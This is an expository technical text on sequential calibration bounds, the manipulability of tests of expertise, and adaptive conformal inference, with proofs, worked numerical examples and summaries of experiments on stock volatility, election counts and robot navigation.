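Fair coin flips force an error of order √T, because the number of heads strays from T/2 by about that much. For more than twenty years nobody could prove that an adversary can force an error of higher order. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) explains why the obvious approach of varying the probability between periods fails. Suppose a million rounds are split into 100 periods of 10,000, with a 1% chance of rain in the first period, 2% in the second and so on. A forecaster who announces the true chance each time makes a separate random error in every period, and these add up to about 3,100. A forecaster who says 50.5% throughout has an error of only about 330, because all the rounds fall in one group and the random errors of different periods can cancel.

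A forecaster can also cover up an earlier calibration error. Suppose it forecast a 50% chance of rain on many days when that was the true probability, but rain fell on fewer than half of them. If rain is now certain, it can keep forecasting 50% until rain has fallen on half of the days with that forecast. These forecasts lower its calibration error, even though it knows they are false.

Qiao and Valiant found two ways for the adversary to limit how much the forecaster can cancel past errors. In early stopping, the adversary waits until the total error is large and then repeats one outcome for all remaining days. If the groups with too much rain hold at least half the error, the adversary chooses rain, and no forecast can then reduce their surplus. Otherwise, it chooses dry days. Either way, at least half the error remains at the end. In sidestepping, the adversary sets the chance of rain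 to a value that doesn't help the forecaster cancel past errors. For example, if the 50% group has a surplus of rain, the adversary next sets the chance to 75%, so further forecasts of 50% add to the surplus on average.

The sign-preservation game reduces this contest to a board game on a row of n cells, each standing for a small range of probabilities. In every round one player, the pointer, picks an empty cell. The other, the labeler, may erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right, and then must write a plus or a minus in the cell. The pointer tries to leave as many signs on the board as possible. The pointer represents the adversary, who chooses the current chance of rain, and the labeler represents the forecaster. A plus marks a group with too much rain and a minus a group with too little. Erasing a sign represents covering up a past error. For example,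 if the chance of rain is now 60%, forecasting 40% will tend to repair a group at 40% that has had too little rain.

On seven cells the pointer can always preserve three signs. It picks cell 4, moves right if the labeler writes a plus and left if the labeler writes a minus, and keeps halving the remaining stretch. This strategy preserves every sign, but it places only about 20 signs on a million cells, so the weather adversary built from it forces a calibration error barely above √T. Qiao and Valiant place many more signs and preserve a substantial fraction of them, which raises the lower bound to T^0.528.

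Dagan and colleagues let the pointer pick an erased cell again, and showed that this version of the game gives both upper and lower bounds on the forecaster's error. A pointer that can keep n^β signs in n^α rounds gives an adversary that forces an error of about T^((β+1)/(α+2)). They proved that no pointer can keep a fixed fraction of n signs in n rounds, which would have made the exponent 2/3 and the old algorithm optimal. When a pick in the right half of the board lets the labeler erase many minus signs on the left, the labeler can write more minus signs and fewer plus signs from then on. Repeating this at every scale limits the pointer to n^(1−ε) surviving signs for some small ε > 0. This limits the forecaster's error to T^(2/3−ε/18), the first improvement on T^(2/3). They also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, using an oblivious adversary.

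They did not compute ε. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, give the first explicit exponent, about 0.66294, with a simpler labeling strategy. Ignoring constant factors, the results compare as follows:

| Result | Type of bound | Total error | At T = 1,000,000 | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | lower | T^0.5 | 1,000 | 0.0010 |
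| Qiao and Valiant | lower | T^0.528 | 1,470 | 0.0015 |
| Dagan and colleagues | lower | T^0.54389 | 1,830 | 0.0018 |
| Dai and Fishelson | upper | T^0.66294 | 9,500 | 0.0095 |
| Foster and Vohra | upper | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.0100 |

The proofs of the improved upper bounds use the minimax theorem, which shows that a suitable forecaster exists but does not supply a practical procedure. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, July 2026) gives a polynomial-time procedure. It feeds estimates of the chance of rain into the procedure of Dagan and colleagues and corrects for the estimation error with an approachability step. Its running time grows as T^(7/2) log T, which is about 2 × 10^22 steps for a million rounds. The grid procedure is the better choice for anyone who needs a calibrated forecaster today, because the newer exponent lowers the error bound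 by at most about 5% at this horizon and the hidden constants may well outweigh that gain.

### When 49.9% and 50.1% count as the same forecast

Calibration error is computed separately for each distinct forecast value. In the ten-day example, if the forecaster had said 20.1%, 20.2% and so on, no two forecasts would be equal and the error would rise from 2 to about 4.4, although the forecasts would barely change. The deterministic counterexample relies on this. Suppose the forecaster alternates between 49.9% and 50.1%, and it rains only on the 49.9% days. The calibration error is about T/2, yet changing every forecast by 0.1 percentage points, to 50%, would make the record perfectly calibrated.

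Two measures remove this sensitivity. Calibration distance is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. Smooth calibration error weights each round's gap between outcome and forecast by a function of the forecast, adds up the weighted gaps, and takes the largest total over all functions that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than the forecast does. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) credits earlier work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues with a deterministic forecaster whose calibration distance is at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence of T rounds, or 2,001 for a million rounds. Because the forecaster is deterministic and the bound covers every sequence, the bound holds even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so it also applies when people react to the forecasts.

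Ji and Gu prove that √T is the best possible order for both measures. Their adversary keeps a running total of rainy days minus forecasts and raises the chance of rain as that total rises. To bring the total back down, the forecaster has to announce more than the already raised chance, which makes its forecasts measurably too extreme. If the total reaches √T/3 in either direction, the adversary keeps the weather the same from then on, so the total cannot move back toward zero. Fair coin flips would not be enough to prove the result, because a forecaster could compensate for past luck by shading its forecasts slightly, with almost no penalty.

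### A forecaster who knows nothing can pass

The grid procedure uses only its own record. It would produce calibrated forecasts of rain, bank failures or coin flips without any other information about them, so a good calibration record does not show that a forecaster knows the subject. Foster and Hart write in *Calibeating* (2022) that this casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise.

Economists have shown that making the test stricter mostly fails to solve this problem. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) describe a tester, Alice, and a self-declared expert, Bob, who gives her a complete theory of how the data arise. Alice's test must be fair, meaning that a true theory passes with high probability. Bob knows nothing about the data but may choose his theory at random. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that for any fair test and any number of periods,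 Bob can randomise so that his theory will probably avoid rejection for that long, whatever the data turn out to be.

The reasoning resembles Hart's. Whatever process generates the data, the true theory passes the test, so a minimax theorem gives a single random choice of theory that passes against every process. Requiring Bob to announce an exchangeable process does not help Alice. Earlier results, including one by Sandroni from 2003, needed to restrict the kind of test Alice could use.

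*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) covers the case closest to weather forecasting, in which the expert announces only the next day's probability. If a true expert passes the test, an ignorant one can pass it too, even if the tester has infinitely many days of data. The theorem requires the test to be Borel, a technical condition that any usable test meets. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that does defeat an ignorant expert, but it requires the expert to commit to a whole theory in advance. Even then, by an earlier theorem of Olszewski and Sandroni, an ignorant expert can delay exposure beyond any fixed date.

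The objection is correct about what a single forecaster's record can prove. It matters less to someone who runs the algorithm for the guarantee itself, since a calibrated 50% forecast for a coin flip is useful information. The theorem also doesn't prevent comparisons between forecasters. If one says 20% and another 80% on the same 1,000 days, at most one of them can match the frequency of rain. Hart notes that the minimax method can also produce a calibrated forecaster that beats any given rival on average squared error, by an amount equal to the rival's squared calibration error. This guarantee, like a regret guarantee, is relative to the rival.

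### Groups and decisions

Another response is to require calibration within groups. If winter and summer are equally long, and it rains on 60% of winter days and 10% of summer days, a forecaster who says 35% every day is calibrated over the whole year but not within either season. To be calibrated in both, the forecasts have to reflect the season. Multicalibration requires small calibration error on every group in a list, where groups may overlap and may depend on the forecast as well as the input. Threshold-calibrated coverage applies a similar idea to prediction sets by checking coverage separately at each threshold the learner has used.

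*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can do better than T^(2/3), even with three groups that do not overlap. Known algorithms come close to this bound, holding the error on each of G groups to about T^(2/3)√(ln G), up to logarithmic factors. In the proof, the input includes the true chance of rain, and the three groups contain the days when the forecast is well above that chance, well below it, and close to it. Forecasts far from the true chance build up error in the first two groups, and forecasts close to it build up random error in the third. The forecaster therefore can't offset earlier errors with later ones, which is how algorithms beat T^(2/3) in ordinary calibration. If the groups depend only on the input and their number stays fixed, the forecaster can still beat T^(2/3) by running a separate copy of an ordinary calibration algorithm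 for every combination of groups (eight copies for three groups).

A guarantee for 1,000 groups over a million rounds allows each group a calibration error of about 26,000, ignoring constants. A group's calibration error cannot exceed its number of rounds, so the bound gives no information about any group with fewer than 26,000 rounds. A safety engineer would usually define groups for rare situations, which are likely to have too few rounds for the bound to be useful.

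Decision calibration is a weaker standard that is easier to achieve. Suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 4, so carrying one is the better choice when the chance of rain is above 25%. Decision calibration requires the forecast probabilities to add up to the number of rainy days, separately over the days with an umbrella and the days without. If the forecasts average 10% over 100 days without one, the user expects a total loss of 40, and because ten of those days are rainy, the actual loss is also 40. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that treating forecasts that pass these tests as the true probabilities gives the best worst-case expected payoff of any policy, over every truth consistent with the tests. Full calibration gives a related guarantee for every decision problem at once. If losses lie between 0 and 1, someone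 who always takes the best action for the stated probability has swap regret of at most twice the calibration error. An ignorant forecaster can meet both standards, so the user's losses can match what the forecasts implied even when a better-informed forecaster might have reduced them.

### Rare events and the limit of resolution

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a one-in-a-million probability in each of a million rounds, and the event happens 1,000 times. The true frequency is one in a thousand, so the forecaster has understated the risk a thousandfold. Its calibration error is |1,000 − 1| = 999, or about 0.001 per round, while the T^(2/3) bound allows 0.01, ten times as much. No algorithm can guarantee an error low enough to rule out this failure over a million rounds, since the lower bound of Dagan and colleagues is 0.0018 per round, ignoring constants. The deterministic forecaster's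 guarantee under the gentler measure doesn't rule it out either, because raising every forecast to one in a thousand would calibrate them with a total change of 999, and the guarantee allows 2,001.

On a grid of 100 cells, the lowest available forecast is 0.5%, so a one-in-a-million risk and a one-in-a-thousand risk get the same forecast.

Anyone could distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from a risk of one in a million by looking at a record of a million rounds. The first would produce 1,000 events, give or take about 32, and the second would produce one on average. But the worst-case guarantee does not ensure that the forecaster will distinguish them, so an engineer who wants assurance about a rare event should also count the events directly.

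Like an error rate, the bound does not restrict which rounds the errors fall in. If the forecaster says "one in a million" in 5,000 of the million rounds, and the event happens in all 5,000, the error is about 5,000, which is within the bound of 10,000.

Average calibration error falls slowly as the number of rounds grows. At the T^(2/3) rate, getting it below one in a thousand takes more than a billion rounds, and getting it below one in a million takes 10^18. A system that made a billion forecasts a day would need about 2.7 million years to make that many. An algorithm that matched the lower bound would still need about 14 trillion rounds, or about 39 years at the same pace. A single catastrophe is enough to matter, but it changes the total calibration error by at most 1, even if the forecaster had given it a probability of zero.

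## Holding an error rate at a chosen target

Neither low regret nor calibration limits how often a learner errs. To keep its error rate close to a target α, the learner needs prediction sets that it can widen or narrow, and a rule for when to do so. Conformal prediction provides the sets, and adaptive conformal inference (ACI) provides the rule.

### Prediction sets from past errors

The first section's method for turning conformity scores into a prediction set is called split conformal prediction because it splits the data between fitting and scoring. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*. With n scores, the threshold is the kth smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If the data are exchangeable, the set then contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α.

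Suppose nine past forecasts of the next day's temperature were off by 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6 and 4.0 degrees. For a target error rate of 20%, the threshold is the eighth smallest of these errors, 2.6 degrees. If the model now forecasts 20 degrees, the prediction set runs from 17.4 to 22.6 degrees.

Rounding matters when n is small. With nine scores and a 5% target, the threshold would be the tenth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to contain every temperature. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) uses a slightly lower threshold, the 1 − α quantile of the n scores alone. With 100 scores and a 10% target, this threshold gives coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%.

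Some models estimate a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. For these models, the score can be the distance from the true value to the nearest limit, counted as negative if the value falls between the limits. The threshold then widens or narrows the band between them.

When data arrive one at a time, the method can add each new example to the scored ones before the next round. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the data are exchangeable and no two scores tie, misses in different rounds are independent, like tosses of a biased coin, even though later sets reuse the data behind earlier ones.

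A heatwave that doubles the model's errors breaks exchangeability. Prediction sets built from the old errors are then too narrow until enough new errors have been recorded.

### The ACI update

Gibbs and Candès start from the idea that requesting the wrong error rate can produce the right one. After a change in the data, sets built for a 10% error rate may miss 25% of the time, while sets built for 3% miss 10% of the time. Nobody knows the right level to request in advance, and it may keep moving. ACI finds it by feedback. Let α(t) be the level requested in round t, and let err(t) be 1 if the set in round t misses and 0 if it covers. Then

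α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where γ is the step size and α stays fixed at the target.

The threshold in round t is the 1 − α(t) quantile of the scores, so a lower α(t) gives a wider set. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits undo one miss. Feedback can push α(t) below 0 or above 1, where it no longer makes sense as an error rate. ACI then uses the set of every possible answer if α(t) is below 0 and the empty set if it is above 1.

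### The proof

The proof has two steps. The first shows that α(t) never leaves the interval from −γ to 1 + γ.

1. Each update moves α(t) by less than γ, since it adds γα or subtracts γ(1 − α).
2. To get below −γ, α(t) would therefore have to be below 0 already and then fall further.
3. Below 0 the set contains every answer, so it cannot miss, and the update raises α(t).
4. Above 1 the set is empty, so it must miss, and the update lowers α(t).

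The second step adds up the updates. Each one changes the running value by γ(α − err(t)), so after T rounds

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(αT − E),

where E is the total number of errors. Rearranging gives

E − αT = (α(1) − α(T+1))/γ.

Since α(T+1) lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the errors exceed the target number αT by at most (α(1) + γ)/γ and fall short of it by at most (1 − α(1) + γ)/γ. Gibbs and Candès state the larger of the two as a single bound:

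|E − αT| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/γ.

With α = α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.905/0.005 = 181, so ACI's error count stays within 181 of the target number for any T. After 18,100 rounds, the error rate is within one percentage point of 10%. The bound is much tighter in the direction that most users care about. Errors exceed the target number by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21 and fall below it by at most 181.

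The argument doesn't use probability, so the bound holds on every path, not only on average, whatever model and scores the learner uses. It also holds if the adversary sees each prediction set before choosing the outcome, because ACI, unlike Hedge, doesn't depend on hiding a random draw.

ACI avoids the coin-flip argument by using the fallback answer in step 3, and the limit on excess errors depends only on that fallback. The empty set in step 4 makes the learner err on purpose, solely to keep the error rate from settling below the target. The proof also requires the learner to find out after every round whether it missed, so it does not cover rounds with missing labels.

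### An adversary that waits

The bound applies to the total number of errors, and an adversary can choose when they occur. Suppose the scored examples stay fixed, and for the first 1,800 rounds the adversary sends outcomes that match the model's forecast exactly. Every prediction set then contains the outcome, and α(t) rises by 0.0005 a round from 0.1 to 1, by which point the sets contain almost nothing.

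The adversary now sends outcomes just outside each set. Every miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, and misses remain possible until α(t) drops below 0, which takes 223 misses in a row. Over all 2,023 rounds the learner has made 223 errors, an overall rate of 11%. The target number is 202.3, so the excess is 20.7, within the limit of 21.

For about the first 200 of those misses, α(t) is above 0.1, so the sets are narrower than those of a method that always uses α = 0.1. If the outcomes in that stretch are only moderately unusual, the fixed method would have covered many of them, so adapting during the quiet period has made ACI more fragile.

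The same reasoning applies to any stretch of the sequence. Between any two rounds, α(t) can fall by at most 1 + 2γ, so a stretch of n rounds contains at most 0.1n + 202 errors.

An operator who cares only about excess errors can cap α(t) at 0.1. The cap never raises α(t), so the limit of 21 still holds. It also prevents more than 23 misses in a row after a quiet period. The drawback is that the sets never get narrower than the nominal 90% sets, and on easy data the error rate settles below 10%.

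### Stock volatility and election night

Gibbs and Candès ran their main experiment on financial markets, where long calms followed by crashes are common. They forecast each day's volatility, measured as the squared return on a stock, using GARCH(1,1), a standard model in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and squared return. They refitted the model every day on the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. The score was the forecast error divided by the forecast, and the quantiles came from the previous 1,250 scores. They compared ACI (α = 0.1, γ = 0.005) with a method that kept the requested error rate fixed at 10%, and tracked coverage over a moving window of 500 trading days.

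The fixed method's coverage strayed far from the 90% target. During the 2008 financial crisis it failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while adaptive conformal inference (ACI) stayed close to the target. ACI's coverage varied across time windows no more than it would if each miss were independent and had a 10% chance of occurring.

Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks and put four in the main comparison because the fixed method clearly failed on them. This selection overstates how often a fixed method fails. It does not similarly inflate ACI's results, because ACI also did well on the other eight stocks, which are plotted in an appendix.

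The theorem does not explain this result, though, because over 500 days it allows up to 252 misses, or coverage of about 50%. The good coverage in each two-year window is an empirical finding about these stocks and this score. When Gibbs and Candès did not divide the forecast error by the forecast, coverage swung much more widely, although the same theorem applied. Dividing by the forecast keeps the scores on a similar scale in calm and turbulent markets, so the level ACI has to find moves less.

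The other experiment imitated *The Washington Post*'s predictions on the night of the 2020 US presidential election. The task was to predict Joe Biden's vote in each of about 3,000 counties from demographic data and the previous election's result, as the counts came in. Eastern counties report before western ones, so the counties already counted are not representative of the rest. Gibbs and Candès sorted the counties by time zone and shuffled them within each zone. Over windows of 300 counties, the fixed method's coverage dropped sharply whenever the time zone changed, while ACI's stayed near 90%. They did not use the real order of reporting, in which large urban counties also tend to come late, so the test covers only part of the drift on a real election night.

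### Choosing the step size

A larger γ gives a tighter bound, as the formula shows for α = α(1) = 0.1:

| Step size γ | Most errors above target | Most errors below target | Misses in a row starting from α(t) = 0.1 | Misses in a row starting from α(t) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 201 | 1,801 | 223 | 2,223 |
| 0.005 | 21 | 181 | 23 | 223 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19 | 3 | 23 |

A large γ makes the sets unstable. At γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take α(t) from 0.1 to −0.035, and the learner then gives the set of all answers for about seven rounds. Long runs of hits make the sets too narrow. The bound is tightest at the largest possible γ, which gives the least useful sets.

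Hallberg Szabadváry (2024), in *Nothing Conformal about Adaptive Conformal Inference*, turns the bound into a rule for choosing γ. Setting γ to max{α(1), 1 − α(1)}/(δT − 1) keeps the error rate within δ of the target after T rounds. With α(1) = 0.1 and a tolerance of one percentage point after 10,000 rounds, γ is 0.9/99, or about 0.009.

This rule does not account for how fast the data change. Gibbs and Candès also study a model in which a hidden state drives the data and the right level to request drifts over time. They bound the typical gap between the true chance of a miss and the target, and this bound is smallest when γ is √(2D), where D is the average change in the right level per round. By this formula, the step of 0.005 is optimal if D is 0.0000125, for example when the right level moves steadily from 0.1 to 0.2 over 8,000 rounds. Even then, and with ideal quantile estimates, the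 bound allows a typical gap of about seven percentage points in a given round.

An operator rarely knows D. Gibbs and Candès chose a step size of 0.005 because it kept α(t) fairly stable and still adapted to the shifts they saw. In their experiments, larger steps also protected against those shifts, while very small ones behaved much like the fixed method. They also tried an update that uses a weighted average of recent errors instead of only the latest one, which made α(t) smoother but changed the results very little.

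### Moving the threshold directly

Many later methods skip α(t) and adjust the score threshold itself. If q(t) is the threshold in round t, the update is

q(t+1) = q(t) + γ(err(t) − α),

and the set contains every answer whose score is at most q(t). A miss raises the threshold and a hit lowers it. If all scores lie between 0 and B, and q(1) does too, the number of errors stays within (B + γ)/γ of the target, according to Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. The proof is the same as before. Once q(t) passes B, every possible answer is in the set, and once it drops below 0, none is. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves a bound of this kind even if the scoring function changes arbitrarily from round to round, and extends it to steps that shrink over time.

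The limit B now serves the same purpose as the set of all answers in ACI. The extremes matter only if the scores have a known maximum, and the bound grows with the range of the scores, as with Hedge.

The two versions also react differently to a sudden change. Suppose the target is 10%, the threshold is 2.6 degrees, and the forecast errors jump to 12 degrees. The direct version keeps its sets finite, but with γ = 0.05 degrees each miss raises the threshold by 0.045 degrees, so it misses about 209 times in a row before the set is wide enough. ACI starting from α(t) = 0.1 with γ = 0.005 misses at most 23 times in a row, but its set may end up including every possible temperature.

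Both updates are a form of online gradient descent, which takes a small step in the direction that would have reduced the last loss. Here the loss is the pinball or quantile loss, which is 1 − α for each unit by which a score exceeds the threshold and α for each unit by which it falls short. The threshold that minimises the total loss over many scores is their 1 − α quantile. Gibbs and Candès note the connection but do not rely on it, because regret compares the learner with a single fixed level and they wanted to track a level that changes over time. Gui and colleagues also note that low regret on this loss does not by itself imply coverage. The coverage guarantee comes from the telescoping sum.

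Wu and colleagues object that the feedback is too coarse, because a set that narrowly misses the outcome causes the same adjustment as one that misses it widely. They add a term that depends on the distance between the score and the threshold. The term grows with the distance at first and then shrinks, so that a single extreme outcome does not move the threshold too far. In their tests on stock prices, electricity demand and temperatures, this gave narrower sets at about the same coverage.

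They also prove an unusually strong local guarantee that allows at most one miss in any ten consecutive rounds when α is 10%. But the theorem requires a step size more than 20 times the largest possible score. With a step that large, a single miss raises the threshold so far that the prediction set contains every answer for most of the next nine rounds.

### From misses to losses

A prediction set either covers or misses, but a bad decision can be slightly or very costly. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same feedback to a number λ that controls how boldly a system acts, such as the speed of a conveyor belt. After each round,

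λ(t+1) = λ(t) + γ(α − loss(t)),

where the loss lies between 0 and 1 and α is now the target for the average loss. A high loss makes the next decision more cautious, and a low loss makes it bolder.

A general decision has no equivalent of the set of all answers, so Lekeufack and colleagues have to assume one. They call a system eventually safe if there is a cautious setting λ_safe and a number of rounds K with the following property. Whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most α, whatever the inputs. A robot, for example, may need several steps to change course, so K can be more than 1. If λ(1) is no lower than λ_safe − γ, the average loss after t rounds, for t of at least K, is at most

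α + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/γ + K)/t.

The proof again shows that λ cannot fall too far. Each update moves λ by at most γ, so before λ can drop below λ_safe − Kγ for the first time, it must spend K rounds below λ_safe. Over those rounds the average loss is at most α, so λ cannot have fallen overall, and it never drops below λ_safe − Kγ. Adding up the updates gives the bound. With λ(1) = 0.1, λ_safe = 0, K = 1 and γ = 0.005, the total loss may exceed α times the number of rounds by up to 21, as with ACI.

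The assumption is trivially true for a prediction set, but for a machine someone has to establish it from knowledge of the machine and its surroundings. A car sliding on ice may have no setting that keeps its average loss low over the next K rounds, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a busy campus junction among pedestrians recorded on video. The controller adjusted how strongly the robot's planner avoided people, with the aim of keeping the average distance to the nearest person at 2 metres or more. One of the baselines used ACI to build prediction sets for the pedestrians' positions and then steered around the sets. Some of the results were:

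| Planner | Time to goal | Closest approach | Average distance to nearest person | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | yes |
| Avoids ACI sets, γ = 0.1 | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | 4.8 m | yes |
| Controller, γ = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | yes |
| Controller, γ = 100 | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | 3.8 m | no |
| Controller, γ = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.6 m | no |
| Always very cautious | never | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | no |

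The controller reached the goal sooner than the planner based on ACI prediction sets because it reacted only to errors that affected the robot's path. The ACI sets grew after any wrong prediction, even about someone far away, and could leave the robot with nowhere to go. Pedestrians sometimes walked into the robot while it stood still.

All six planners kept an average distance of more than 3 metres, so all met the 2-metre target, including the one that ignored people. Three of the six collided with someone. To avoid collisions, the controller needed a step size large enough for quick reactions. The theorem doesn't help choose that step size, because it bounds only the average distance. The evidence for larger steps comes from one scene.

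The other two tests were simulations in which the average was closer to what the operator cares about. On an assembly line, the controller set the belt speed so that a robot failed to grasp at most 5% of items. Over 1,000 runs it met the target and did about as well as a method that knew the best speed for that target in advance. Two standard bandit algorithms exceeded the limit. In a stock-trading simulation, the controller held losses to the chosen 25% a year with both a good and a bad forecasting model. The guarantee covers only losses, and the controller earned high returns only with the good model.

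### Is anything conformal about it?

Hallberg Szabadváry points out that the proof of ACI's guarantee does not use conformity scores. The proof only requires that the prediction set include every possible label when ACI's adjusted error level is below 0, and no labels when that level is above 1. Between 0 and 1, the set can be anything, even random. His extreme example is a coin-flip predictor, a randomised version of the learner described earlier, which meets its target using only full and empty sets.

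He still argues that the sets should at least be nested, so that requesting a lower error rate never gives a smaller set. Otherwise a predictor could claim more confidence in a set than in a larger set that contains it. But many ordinary statistical methods give nested sets without conformal calibration, and some are much faster to compute.

His experiments compared the two kinds of predictor on three tasks at a 10% target, averaging over 1,000 runs. The first task used simulated data in which the true relationship changed abruptly twice. In the second, the models learned from white wines and predicted the quality of red ones. The third was to recognise handwritten digits.

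| Data | Predictor | Error rate without ACI | Error rate with ACI | Infinite intervals with ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, abrupt changes | conformal | 16.4% | 10.2% | 0.66% |
| Simulated, abrupt changes | ordinary | 16.1% | 10.2% | 3.0% |
| Wine | conformal | 21.0% | 10.3% | 0.22% |
| Wine | ordinary | 6.6% | 9.3% | 0.004% |
| Digits | conformal | 15.2% | 10.2% | not applicable |
| Digits | ordinary | 1.5% | 8.5% | not applicable |

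ACI brought every error rate closer to 10%, so the feedback corrects the error rate with either kind of predictor. Neither kind was better throughout. On the simulated data, the conformal method produced infinite intervals less often, but the ordinary one was about 11 times faster. On wine, the ordinary method did better, partly because it could train on all 4,898 white wines while the conformal one had to set a quarter aside for scoring. On digits, the conformal method included fewer wrong labels, 0.046 per image against 0.072. Hallberg Szabadváry calls the results far from conclusive.

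The critique establishes where the worst-case guarantee comes from, but conformal calibration still adds a guarantee that ACI's theorem lacks. If the data are exchangeable, each prediction set covers the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α in its own round, not just on average over many rounds.

Constant feedback removes part of that benefit. Suppose every set covers with probability exactly 90% and misses are independent. Chance alone typically makes the number of misses in a million rounds differ from 100,000 by about 300. ACI with the settings above allows at most 21 more than 100,000 or 181 fewer. It therefore has to widen its sets after bad luck and narrow them after good luck, even though nothing about the data has changed.

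Gui and colleagues work out how much of this drawback is unavoidable. They require the error rate after T rounds to stay within κT^(−ρ) of the target on every sequence, where κ is a constant and a larger ρ is a stricter demand. They count the rounds, on i.i.d. data, in which a method hits and an ideal 90% method misses, or the reverse. The smallest achievable count grows like √T if ρ is at most 1/2, and like T^ρ if ρ is larger. The √T growth comes from having to estimate the quantile, which is necessary anyway. ACI with a constant step has ρ = 1, so it disagrees with the ideal method in a constant share of rounds, however long it runs.

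Their own method uses split conformal prediction except when the error count could otherwise go outside its limits. If a miss in the current round would take the count above its upper limit, the learner gives the set of all answers. If a hit would leave the count below its lower limit, it gives the empty set. In simulations of 250,000 i.i.d. rounds with ρ = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the overrides barely worsened performance. The overrides alone secure the worst-case bound, which confirms Hallberg Szabadváry's point, but the conformal sets still provide good coverage in each round when the data are well behaved.

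The looser limit lets an adversary cause a longer run of misses. At round 100,000, with ρ = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the limit is about 1,580 errors above target. If an adversary has kept the error count on target until then, it can cause more than 1,700 misses in a row before the first override, compared with 223 for ACI. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative when the data drift.

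## Checking that a coverage guarantee is not met by useless answers

A learner can reach 90% coverage without looking at the inputs by giving the set of all answers in nine rounds out of ten and the empty set in the tenth. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues call this cheating in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022). It is hard to beat by the usual measure, the gap between the number of errors and the target number. Its gap is never more than one, whereas ACI with a step size of 0.005 guarantees only a gap of at most 181. An adversary cannot change the learner's error count, because every outcome lies in the set of all answers and none lies in the empty set.

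The cheating learner's average coverage is exactly 90%, but its chance of covering in any particular round is either 100% or 0%. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) therefore add up the absolute gap between the chance of covering and the target in each round, so that gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel. Over 1,000 rounds, the cheating learner has a gap of 0.1 in 900 rounds and 0.9 in the other 100, for a total of 180. They prove that for targets of 50% or more, a learner that gives only full and empty sets can have perfect long-run coverage while this total grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

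An average error rate can also hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients are children, and its prediction sets miss the true answer for 5% of adults and 55% of children. The overall error rate is 10%, as promised. A model trained mostly on adults could easily produce this result without anyone cheating.

### Coverage by group and by threshold

Bastani and colleagues require the right coverage within each of many subsets of the rounds. The operator lists possibly overlapping groups of inputs, such as children or patients on a certain drug. The method divides the range of possible thresholds into equal buckets. Each group and bucket together define a cell, made up of the rounds where the input belonged to that group and the learner's threshold fell in that bucket. Coverage in every cell must be close to the target, with a tolerance that shrinks as the cell gains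 rounds. The cheating learner fails because its coverage is 100% in the top bucket and 0% in the bottom one.

Their algorithm, MVP, is a relative of the grid procedure for calibrated probabilities:

1. For each cell, keep a running count of hits minus the target number of hits.
2. When an input arrives, combine the counts of all the groups it belongs to into one score per bucket. Cells far from their target get the most weight.
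3. Find two neighbouring buckets where one has covered too often and the other too rarely. Choose at random between a threshold just below their shared edge and one exactly on it, with odds that balance the two scores.
4. If every bucket has covered too often, use the lowest threshold, and if every bucket has covered too rarely, use the highest.

The two thresholds in step 3 are almost equal, so the random draw barely changes the prediction set. It mainly determines which bucket the round counts towards.

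The guarantee requires a smooth adversary, meaning one that does not concentrate the scores in a very narrow range. If every score were exactly 0.5, any threshold would cover every round or none, and only random switching between thresholds could give 90% coverage. Bastani and colleagues point out that adding a little random noise to the scores enforces smoothness. In this extreme case, though, the noise alone would determine which rounds are not covered.

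The guarantee also weakens as the number of cells grows. With 10 groups and 20 buckets, the bound on coverage error in a cell with n rounds is about 33/√n, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. This gives 3.3 percentage points for a cell with a million rounds and 33 points for one with 10,000. A simpler analysis bounds the error count in each cell by about 2,300 over a million rounds, or 4.6 points for a cell with 50,000 rounds. Both bounds are loose for rare groups, whose cells contain few rounds.

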